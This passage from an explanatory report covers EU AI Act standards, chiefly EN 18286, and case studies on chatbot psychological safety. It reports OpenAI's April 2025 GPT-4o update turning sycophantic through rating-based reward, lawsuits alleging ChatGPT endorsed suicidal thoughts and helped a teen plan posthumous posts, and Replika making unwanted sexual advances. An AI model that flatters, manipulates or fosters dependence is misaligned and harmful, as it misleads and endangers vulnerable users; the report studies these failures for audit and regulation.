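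The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service, had early doubts about international standards. Its *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023) compared the planned standards with the draft law and identified gaps that European standards would have to fill. The main gap, according to JRC's October 2024 brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, is that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act protects the individuals whom AI may affect.

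Suppose the essay company's objective is to win contracts with 200 schools. If its managers ask what threatens that objective, they will think of bad publicity, a fine or a cheaper rival. A pupil whose essay about wanting to die goes unread threatens the objective only if someone finds out. If the managers instead ask whom the program could hurt, that pupil will be near the top of their list.

The contrast is smaller for ISO/IEC 42001 because its impact assessment starts from the people affected, although the company still judges its risks by its own criteria.

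The JRC also wanted standards to cover each product from the first idea to its use by customers, and to state requirements clearly enough to verify. It called ISO/IEC 42001 "not aligned in objectives and approach" with the Act, although some of its clauses could be reused. The brief presents only its seven authors' views, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same reason for requesting a new standard.

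The CEN and CENELEC committee on AI had reached a similar view. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports that by September 2024 the committee had declined to develop two other key standards, on risk management and trustworthiness, jointly with ISO and IEC, and had adopted the proposal that became EN 18286. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) made this preference a rule by allowing harmonised standards to build on ISO or IEC texts only if these are compatible with the Act's definitions, objectives and duties.

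### From the request to the Official Journal

The 2025 request replaced the one from 2023, partly because CEN and CENELEC had reported significant delays. It set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, which they also missed. In October 2025, the draft of EN 18286 went out for public enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies collect comments.

Sources differ on when EN 18286 was approved. CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), shows that the formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) also places the approval in June. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, gives the adoption date as 12 July. On 24 July, BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) announced that the standard had been published.

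EN 18286 is the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. It gained special legal status on 14 October 2026, when the Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The standard's publication alone had not given it that status.

Standards of this kind help to decide what the law means in practice, so it matters who writes them and who can read them. According to CEN-CENELEC, the consumer organisation ANEC took part in the drafting from the beginning. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, nevertheless asked the Commission for more openness about how such standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Standards bodies sell the finished texts, but the EU's Court of Justice found in March 2024 that there is an overriding public interest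 in disclosing harmonised standards. The European Commission accepts that people may request the AI standards under the EU's access-to-documents rules.

### What the standard requires for each AI system

In the enquiry draft of EN 18286, the clauses on leadership, planning and support resemble those of ISO/IEC 42001. The main difference is two long clauses on developing an AI system and looking after it once customers have it. CEN and CENELEC may have changed the draft's wording before publication.

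The provider begins with a *strategy for regulatory compliance*. The provider lists the AI systems that the management system covers, finds out which legal requirements apply to each system at any point in its life, and documents how it will meet them. The strategy must cover the quality management system itself, the Act's requirements for the product, data management, monitoring after sale and serious incidents.

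The provider chooses how to meet each product requirement. It can follow a harmonised standard, a specification adopted by the Commission, another standard or its own technical solution. In the draft's example, a company that makes AI-enabled fall detectors develops its own solution from an in-depth risk assessment. The essay company might similarly design its own test of whether the program marks second-language writers fairly.

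The provider then determines the stages of the system's life cycle and controls the work in each, from design through testing to changes after release. The draft distinguishes verification from validation. Suppose the essay company specifies that the program's mark must fall within one grade of a teacher's mark for 95% of essays. *Verification* means obtaining objective evidence that the program does this. *Validation* also means checking whether the specification is adequate for the intended purpose. The program could pass verification on 2,000 essays by native speakers and fail validation because many pupils in the schools that will use it write in a second language.

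For risks to fundamental rights, the draft suggests several ways to verify that a safeguard works, including consulting the people affected, testing in real conditions and independent expert review. These are options, so a provider could choose the cheapest.

Data management has its own subclause and must form part of the compliance strategy. According to the JRC brief, the Commission's scientists wanted providers to choose data measures that fit the risks they had identified, and to produce evidence that the measures work. The essay company would then have to show that its test data contained enough essays by the pupils it worried about.

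After release, the provider must monitor the system in use and handle complaints. The draft defines a complaint as a claim that the system breaks a legal requirement or "has caused or is causing harm". A parent who reports that a comment from the program made a child cry has therefore made a complaint, even if the program worked as specified.

The provider must also have procedures for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. Serious incidents include any malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. If a pupil wrote an essay about wanting to die, the program corrected only the punctuation, and the pupil then attempted suicide, the provider would have to investigate whether the program had contributed.

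The draft's definitions are more useful for users' psychological safety than those in ISO/IEC 42001. The draft states that harm can be psychological and defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. When judging the severity of a risk to fundamental rights, providers must consider whether it affects people under 18. If the essay company's files listed no psychological risks, an auditor could point to the definition that includes psychological harm.

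The European draft also defines "requirement" more narrowly than ISO/IEC 42001. The ISO definition includes needs implied by custom, while the draft's covers only those that are "stated and obligatory". An auditor therefore could not record a nonconformity merely because schools generally expect a person to read each essay. The auditor would have to find that duty in the law, the company's own documents or another binding text.

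The two standards compare as follows:

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of quality | Not a central term; the organisation works towards its own AI policy and objectives | Meeting the legal requirements that apply to the AI system |
| Meaning of risk | The effect of uncertainty, good or bad | Probability of harm combined with its severity |
| What it governs | The organisation's work with AI, within a scope it chooses | The AI systems a provider supplies, throughout their life cycle |
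| Who it is for | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI | Providers of AI systems, mainly high-risk ones |
| Legal effect in the EU | None of its own | Presumption of conformity with Article 17(1) and part of Article 11(1) of the AI Act |

EN 18286 also defines quality differently from ISO 9001, whose definition includes customers' expectations. If a school finds the essay program slow and ugly, that is not a quality problem under EN 18286.

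EN 18286 still lets the company choose its own test limits. The JRC thought that standards might be unable to prescribe accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system, and expected them to regulate how providers choose and justify their own. The essay company would still pick the 95%, but it would have to defend it as adequate for protecting pupils, and an authority could disagree.

### What the presumption of conformity covers

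If a provider follows a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal, authorities must assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers (the *presumption of conformity*). According to the European Commission, the authorities then have to prove that the provider does not comply. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that meets the requirements in another way has to prove that it complies.

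For EN 18286, the presumption covers Article 17(1), which lists what a provider's quality management system must contain. It also covers part of Article 11(1), which requires a provider to prepare technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date. The Commission had not requested a separate standard for documentation and wanted the other standards, especially EN 18286, to cover it.

The presumption does not cover the Act's other requirements for the AI system itself, which concern risk management, data, logging, information for customers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. EN 18286 requires a provider to have procedures for many of these, but a good procedure creates no presumption that its result complies. If the essay program gave second-language writers unfairly low marks, the company could cite EN 18286 to support its claim to have a proper quality system,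 but not its claim that the program was accurate enough.

Some of the publicity obscures this limit. CEN-CENELEC tells consumers that the standard means "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI" and that it addresses human oversight and data quality. Its *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* is more precise. It links the standard mainly to Article 17 and describes it as one of the first building blocks of a larger set. Much of that set is unfinished. For example, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which covers logging, was still a draft in summer 2026.

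A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can probably reuse many of its procedures, since an annex to the draft maps the clauses of the two standards to each other. However, the certificate does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

### When the duties begin

The AI Act has two classes of high-risk system. The first covers systems for the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. The second covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, where those laws require an outside assessment. An example is software that helps diagnose cancer and counts as a medical device.

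The duties were due to apply from August 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for Annex I systems. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed both dates. Providers of Annex III systems now have until 2 December 2027, and providers of Annex I systems until 2 August 2028.

Supporters of a delay could argue that, without the standards, companies would have had to comply without knowing what authorities would accept. The downside is that schools, employers and police forces can use high-risk systems for 16 more months before the providers have to meet these duties.

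The regulation also changed the duties themselves. Providers may scale their quality management system to the size of their organisation, as long as they keep the rigour needed for compliance, and smaller firms may use a simplified form for technical documentation. The European Union also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies an AI model for it, specifying the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. StackAware once accepted a security risk because it thought it was too small to negotiate with OpenAI. A small provider of a high-risk system could cite this requirement in negotiations, though it might still struggle to get good terms.

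### Who checks: the provider, a notified body or a product certifier

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment. For most Annex III systems, this is a self-assessment called *internal control*. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17 and that the technical documentation shows compliance with the product requirements. It then signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the system. *ISO/IEC 42001 and EU AI Act*, published by the IT auditors' association ISACA, notes that this process makes disciplined documentation, testing and monitoring especially important.

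The essay company could therefore legally sell its program without any outside examination. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which is voluntary and based on looser requirements, would at least mean that an independent auditor had audited the company. Authorities can later investigate a self-assessed product and order the provider to correct or withdraw it, but pupils would already be using it.

The rule is stricter for biometric systems, including those that recognise emotions. Their providers may choose internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards, or equivalent Commission specifications, for the product requirements. Otherwise a notified body must assess the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can ask for more evidence or further tests, and it audits the provider periodically afterwards.

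AI in products covered by Annex I goes through the assessment the product already needs. For a medical device, the notified body that examines the device often assesses the AI too. The European Union amended the Act in 2026 to state expressly that this assessment must include the provider's quality management system. A notified body can see much more of a product than an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor normally does, but its status alone guarantees little, since PIP's certifier was also a notified body.

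In voluntary product certification, a certifier evaluates the product itself against the criteria of a certification scheme, and the certificate applies to that product. ISO/IEC 17065 sets requirements for bodies that certify products, processes or services. A scheme for chatbots could require 500 test conversations with simulated users in crisis, set a pass mark and have the certifier repeat the test after each major update. A buyer could then learn from the certificate how the chatbot performed, which ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 leave open. But someone would first have to write good criteria, because ISO/IEC 17065 contains none for chatbots. The certificate also generally would not replace the assessment that the Act requires.

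### A product-level check of emotion recognition

In January 2026, three researchers in Graz, Austria, described what it takes to examine a single AI product in detail. Their paper, *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, covers the software behind RIOT, an art installation that uses a webcam to detect emotion in a viewer's facial expressions and changes the film accordingly. They used Fraunhofer's assessment catalogue, but Fraunhofer did not carry out the assessment.

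The original software was no longer maintained, so the researchers rebuilt its neural network and assessed the copy. The training and test data contained too little information about people's age and ethnicity to show whether the system worked equally well for different groups. Technical tests then revealed further problems, including uneven performance that someone reading only the documentation could have missed. The researchers adapted the data, improved the model and its documentation, and repeated the assessment. The new version was more accurate and reliable, performed fairly across demographic groups, and met the criteria they examined.

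Unlike a management-system audit, the catalogue required the researchers to measure how the software performed on different faces, and they fixed the product as a result.

The exercise was still far from independent certification. The same team rebuilt, repaired and graded the system. The team assessed only reliability and fairness, two of the catalogue's six dimensions, and lacked time for others with a similar level of risk. The improved system could therefore have had serious problems with, for example, data protection.

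The Act lists emotion recognition among the biometric uses in Annex III. If harmonised standards or equivalent specifications for the product requirements are still missing in December 2027, a company selling such a system in the EU will need a notified body's assessment, however careful its own has been.

### General and companion chatbots

Most conversational chatbots fall outside both high-risk classes. Whether a system falls under Annex III depends mainly on its *intended purpose*, which the provider defines in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A company that sells a chatbot as a friendly companion has not intended it for education, employment or any other listed area. The company can foresee that lonely or suicidal people will confide in the chatbot, but foreseeable use alone does not make a system high-risk.

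The same chatbot could enter the high-risk class if the company changed what it was for. If the company advertised it as a treatment for depression, it might become a medical device that needs outside assessment. If it inferred users' emotions from their faces or voices, it would probably count as an emotion recognition system. Inferring sadness from typed words would not count, because the Act's definition requires biometric data.

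A customer can also change the purpose of an AI system. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants may become the provider of a high-risk system and take on all of a provider's duties. The European Union requires the original developer to help the new provider with documentation and technical access, but the developer can avoid this duty by clearly stating, for example in its terms, that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one.

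Other parts of the Act still apply to chatbots outside the high-risk classes. Article 50 requires providers to make sure that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) notes that the 2026 postponement did not affect this rule, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The rule directly addresses chatbots that pose as human, but it does much less about emotional dependence, because people can grow attached to a chatbot even when they know it is an AI.

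Article 5 bans AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, and AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social situation. A chatbot that talked a distressed teenager out of seeking help might break this ban. A breach would be harder to prove for a chatbot that begs a user to stay for five more minutes, because an authority would have to show that the pleading impaired the user's ability to decide and was likely to cause significant harm.

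The 2026 regulation added bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images, video or sound of identifiable people without their consent. The bans apply to providers that intend such output and to those whose systems lack reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it. Compliance here depends on what the product can do and how well its safeguards work, regardless of the provider's procedures. The bans matter for companion apps that create pictures or voices, but they would not normally apply to a chatbot that makes sexual advances in text.

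Developers of the general-purpose models behind many chatbots have separate duties, which became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The harmonised standards requested so far do not cover these duties. The European Commission has instead endorsed a voluntary code of practice, but following it does not create a presumption of conformity.

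A companion-chatbot company with no high-risk products could still adopt EN 18286. It would get a method for managing risks, including psychological harm, and for monitoring each product after release. But it would gain no presumption of conformity, because it has no duty under Article 17, and it would have to choose its own requirements to replace the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

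## ChatGPT in 2025 and 2026: user psychological safety as a managed risk

A chatbot company that sets its own requirements for limiting psychological harm also has to test its product against them and act on the results. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that broke its own requirement of this kind, then withdrew that version within days. The case also shows that this risk can arise in a general assistant not designed for emotional support.

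The earliest public date for OpenAI's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is 10 June 2026, more than a year after the episode, so it is not known whether OpenAI was certified at the time.

### The April 2025 update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or good sense. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It might, for example, have praised a user for an impulsive plan to cut off their family. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

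The problem came from training. OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

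OpenAI tested the combined model with offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The safety evaluations mostly tested for harm by malicious users, although they also covered questions about suicide and health. None of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

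The A/B test was poorly suited to finding sycophancy, because flattery can raise the approval it measures. Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the good test results, and it released the model. A week later, it described that decision as "the wrong call".

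### Verification, release criteria and change control

OpenAI already had a written requirement on sycophancy in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the document has "an entire section" on the subject. But OpenAI did not verify that the updated model met this requirement. Its researchers were already studying emotional reliance and the tendency of models to mirror their users, but that work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI had also foreseen the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o and discussed it for some time.

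The release criteria were weak too, because the testers' doubts did not automatically stop or delay a launch. OpenAI would release very little if it held back every update that felt odd to somebody, but it could have decided in advance what such a doubt should trigger. For example, if two testers found a model's manner strange, it could have required a third person to find out why before launch. Such a rule would have delayed the launch by a few days.

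Change control worked better after the release than before it. OpenAI watched early reactions for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users had no warning that their chatbot's personality would change, because OpenAI had expected the update's effect to be subtle and had not announced it in advance.

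OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and publish the known limitations of each update.

If a certified company released such a model, an auditor could reasonably record a nonconformity, because the model would not meet the company's own stated requirement.

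### How many users show signs of distress

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users might be in serious difficulty. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company's staff wrote detailed guides to the warning signs, had outside clinicians review them, and used them to detect relevant conversations. OpenAI also tested how well an updated GPT-5, by then the default model, responded to difficult conversations.

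| Area | Users per week | Messages | Acceptable answers in hard tests, August model to October model | Reduction in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% to 92% | 39% |
| Signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% to 91% | 52% |
| Signs of heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% to 97% | 42% |

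With 500 million weekly users, 0.07% would be 350,000 people and 0.15% would be 750,000. The groups overlap, so adding the figures would count some people twice. The figures are also not evidence that ChatGPT caused the distress, since people with psychosis or suicidal thoughts use ordinary products too. The cause hardly matters for a risk assessment, because the company knows that these people will be among its users and can plan for them.

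Rare conditions are hard to count because false positives can outnumber real cases. Suppose that 70 in every 100,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds 63 of them, but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other users, will flag about 163 people. That estimate is more than twice the true number, and most of the people flagged will not have shown these signs. A stricter detector would wrongly flag fewer people but miss more who need help. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

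OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to make the models fail, so a score of 91% does not mean that 9% of ordinary conversations about suicide go wrong. It estimated that in real use, answers falling short of its guidelines had become 65% rarer for the first two areas and about 80% rarer for emotional attachment. It did not give the starting rate, so these figures don't show how common such answers still are.

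OpenAI also defined a good answer, trained the model to meet that definition and ran the test. It had outside psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 answers, but they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A score of 97% therefore looks more precise than the professional judgement behind it.

In a change directly relevant to the failure in April, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models. It had earlier admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, as THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reported. When it later tested such conversations, it estimated that its newest models stayed over 95% reliable on a difficult set about suicide and self-harm.

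### What 981 people did with ChatGPT for four weeks

Testing a chatbot's answers cannot show how they affect the people who read them. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 adults who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Seven of the eleven researchers worked at the MIT Media Lab and four at OpenAI.

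The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, combining three ways of communicating with three kinds of conversation. Participants used text, a neutral, professional voice, or a more expressive, engaging voice. They talked about anything they liked, a set personal topic such as what they were grateful for, or a set impersonal one such as how historical events shaped technology. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with harmful effects.

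On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so both changes may have had causes unrelated to ChatGPT, such as a holiday in the middle of the month.

Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable than those who spent less. This is the trial's best-known result, but the researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, so it does not prove that heavy use causes loneliness. They adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which rules out the explanation that people who were already lonelier simply used the chatbot more. But someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and also talked to ChatGPT more. To test the effect of time, researchers would have to randomly assign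 some people to use the chatbot for longer.

The random assignment gives stronger evidence about design. People with the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 minutes for those who typed. Among people who spent similar amounts of time with the chatbot, those who used either voice were less lonely and dependent than those who typed, but that advantage faded with heavy use. An automated classifier also flagged 14% of the engaging voice's messages for failing to notice that a user was uncomfortable or needed space, compared with 3% of the chatbot's messages in text conversations. Fang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have cut people off in spoken conversation before they finished a thought. A company that adds a voice to its chatbot should therefore reassess the impact on users, even if the model stays the same.

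Making a chatbot colder does not necessarily make it safer. The neutral voice failed to offer support more often, and people who used it heavily socialised less than heavy users of text. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were also associated with greater dependence, so a company that looked for dependence only in emotional conversations would miss some of it.

### Other evidence of harm and benefit

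A 2026 review in *JMIR Mental Health*, by researchers at Northeastern University London and King's College London, covers research on companion chatbots and general assistants. Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing*, reports that the review links extensive use to addiction-like attachment, worsened symptoms, harmful advice and suicidal acts. The review also mentions benefits, including short-term relief from loneliness. The article's full headline states that chatbots "appear to be causing" serious harm, a stronger claim than the links the article describes. A review cannot establish causes that the underlying studies did not test.

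Some of the better evidence for benefit comes from an older experiment, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), in which participants used a chatbot daily for a week. They felt less lonely after each session, and on most days less lonely than a control group. But the control group's loneliness also fell, perhaps because daily check-ins from researchers felt caring. The experiment is stronger evidence of short-term relief than of lasting improvement. Someone can feel better after every conversation and still see fewer friends by the end of the month, so a company should measure both how users feel after conversations and how their social contact changes over time.

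### The lawsuits

Court cases give much more detail than surveys about how a conversation can go wrong, but they cannot show how often this happens, and most of the detail comes from one side of the dispute.

The parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide filed one of the first lawsuits, *Raine v. OpenAI*, in California in August 2025. They argue that ChatGPT was a defective product that did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI under one judge. The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*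 (2026). By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 cases, The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports.

A newer case concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and romanticised death. It also alleges that when he asked in late March whether he should kill himself, ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert emergency services. In April, according to the complaint, he told ChatGPT that he wanted to schedule social media posts to appear after his death, and it helped him. If the allegations are true, these failures happened months after OpenAI published its improved test scores. One case does not show that the average scores were wrong, but OpenAI would need to find out whether its tests included anything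 like it.

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. Under strict product liability, claimants have to show that a product was defective, but not that its maker was careless. If the court agrees with OpenAI, the families will rely more on their negligence claims, which depend on whether the company took reasonable care. Its risk assessments, test results and release decisions would then matter even more. Whether ChatGPT is a product was still undecided in December 2026.

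A parallel federal case concerns a murder-suicide in which, the claimants say, ChatGPT's design deepened a mentally unwell man's delusions. OpenAI argued that the case was too similar to one in state court, but a judge let it proceed, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

On 14 October 2026, eight US states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Florida had already sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states' main claim is that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. The states also allege that the models' sycophancy and imitation of emotion are ways to build dependency, and that OpenAI rushed out models with too little safety testing.

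OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect", according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company added that it wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

Lawsuits like these may tempt some companies to leave risks out of their records. A risk register that names emotional dependence helps an auditor, but a claimant's lawyer could use it to show that the company knew about the risk. A company with no such record, however, would struggle to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

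### Safeguards since 2025

OpenAI began adding safeguards before most of these cases. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls, which let parents link their accounts to their children's and adjust the settings. OpenAI called them a first step towards predicting users' ages automatically, according to Biometric Update's *ChatGPT launches parental controls*. That month it also tested a system that sends sensitive messages to a model better suited to them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch applies to individual messages and that ChatGPT tells users which model is answering if they ask (quoted in Willison, 2025). By the end of October, OpenAI had also expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take a break during long sessions.

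Checking messages one at a time can miss that a person's condition is gradually worsening over a conversation, because no single message may look alarming. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published on 14 May, describes updates meant to detect risk that builds over time.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that users are placed in it automatically if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18. The teenage version encourages breaks and makes clear that ChatGPT has no consciousness or feelings, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026). An adult placed there by mistake can leave by verifying their age.

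Age prediction can mistake adults for teenagers or teenagers for adults, and only the first error is likely to produce complaints. Suppose a chatbot has 9 million adult users and 1 million teenage users, and its system recognises 90% of the teenagers but mistakes 5% of the adults for teenagers. Then 450,000 adults get the restricted version, and many of them will complain. But 100,000 teenagers get the adult version, and few will report it. A company that judged the system by complaints would try to restrict fewer adults, which could let more teenagers through.

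Parental controls work only if parents see a reason to use them. Mathias Habib's father told The San Francisco Focal that the family had thought Mathias was "totally safe" with ChatGPT. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards — but Safety Gaps Remain* (2026) notes that parents who do use the controls are still limited in what they can monitor.

The October 2025 results are evidence that OpenAI improved the model's answers, but they come from the company and do not measure whether users fared better. OpenAI could test this by introducing a safeguard for a random half of its users first and comparing the two halves. If break reminders worked, for example, people who received them should have fewer very long sessions at night. A study of users in crisis would need more care, because researchers could not ethically withhold a safeguard they already knew to be effective.

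### Records an auditor could ask for

An auditor can do little with a company's assurance that it takes mental health seriously. The April 2025 episode suggests which records would show whether the company manages the risk:

| Question | Record | What the auditor should check |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company identify the risk? | Dated impact assessments and risk register | Whether flattery and emotional reliance appear before an incident, or only afterwards |
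| Did it test for the risk? | Test plan, pass mark and results for the version released | Whether the company set the pass mark before it saw the results |
| Who approved the release? | Signed decision, with the testers' objections attached | Whether anyone investigated the objections |
| Did it monitor the product? | Counts of worrying conversations, complaints and incident reports | Whether an increase led to an investigation, and whether the method of counting had changed |
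| Did it correct the problem? | Analysis of the cause, revised procedure and files on later releases | Whether later releases followed the revised procedure |

OpenAI has published much of this for the April update, including its account of the cause and its plans for a better process. The files on later releases would be more informative because they would show whether the company kept its promises. An auditor could pick three updates from 2026 and ask for the sycophancy results, the testers' comments and the name of the person who approved each release. One of the three should be an update that users liked and some testers did not. If behavioural problems had never delayed a launch since May 2025, the models might have behaved well, but the auditor should check that OpenAI was applying the rule.

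The version number matters in each of these files because testing each change separately would not show how the model behaved with all of them combined. Changing the system prompt can also alter the product without changing the model, as OpenAI's emergency repair did. The auditor should ask whether such a change requires new tests, and who may skip them in an emergency.

For monitoring, the auditor should ask to see how the company checks conversations that its detector did not flag. Clinicians could read a random sample, with proper protection for users' privacy, but conversations about suicidal planning are so rare that the sample would contain very few. The company could find more by sampling more heavily from long conversations, late-night sessions and accounts that later led to a complaint.

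## Replika and Character.AI: keeping limits between chatbot and user

Some people come to treat ChatGPT as a friend, though it is a general assistant. Companion chatbots are designed for friendship or romance, so their makers have to decide how far the chatbot may go in encouraging users' affection. Replika, which the company Luka launched in 2017, gives each user an AI friend with an animated body. Character.AI lets people talk to thousands of characters, many written by other users.

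### Six limits

Boundary protection is too broad to audit as a single item. It covers at least six limits, and each needs its own rule:

| Limit | Example of a rule that someone could check | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual and romantic conduct | No sexual messages or pictures unless an adult has chosen a romantic mode, and none after "stop" | In role-play, "stop" may belong to the story |
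| Users' age | No romantic role-play on accounts that the system judges to be under 18 | Children give false ages |
| Honesty about being a machine | A plain answer whenever a user sincerely asks | A character may claim to be human as part of the fiction |
| Refusals and goodbyes | One short reply to a goodbye, with no question, reproach or new topic | Some users say goodbye and carry on talking |
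| Other people | No claim to be better than friends or family, and no advice to hide things from them | Some relatives really are dangerous |
| Professional roles | No claim to be a therapist, and a human source of help for users in crisis | The user may refuse the help |

A company could reasonably choose stricter or looser rules. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for undesirable chatbot behaviour, shows how detailed a rule can be. Its test for "engagement hooks" lists cliffhangers, loose ends that give users a reason to return, guilt over their absence and promises to be always available. Two people using this list would probably agree about most conversations, and would agree more often than if they were asked only whether a chatbot was clingy.

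The limits can also conflict. A user may mention suicidal thoughts and then refuse the crisis line the chatbot suggests. Respecting the refusal would mean dropping the subject, but the chatbot may then become the user's only support. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 such conversations and counted how many refusals it took before each one stopped recommending outside help. Flagship models were among both the quickest and the slowest to stop, and all four Claude models were among the quickest. A company therefore has to decide in advance which limit takes priority.

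### Unwanted advances on Replika

Some of the most detailed evidence of broken limits comes from app reviews. For *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (2025), Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi collected 154,315 English-language reviews of Replika from the US Google Play Store, dated September 2017 to October 2023. They removed very short and very long reviews and used software to select the 35,105 with a negative tone. GPT-3.5 Turbo then flagged 1,040 that seemed to complain of unwanted sexual behaviour. Human annotators read all of these and rejected 240, leaving 800. The researchers sorted the 800 by what happened and how the user reacted, and a review could fall under several headings.

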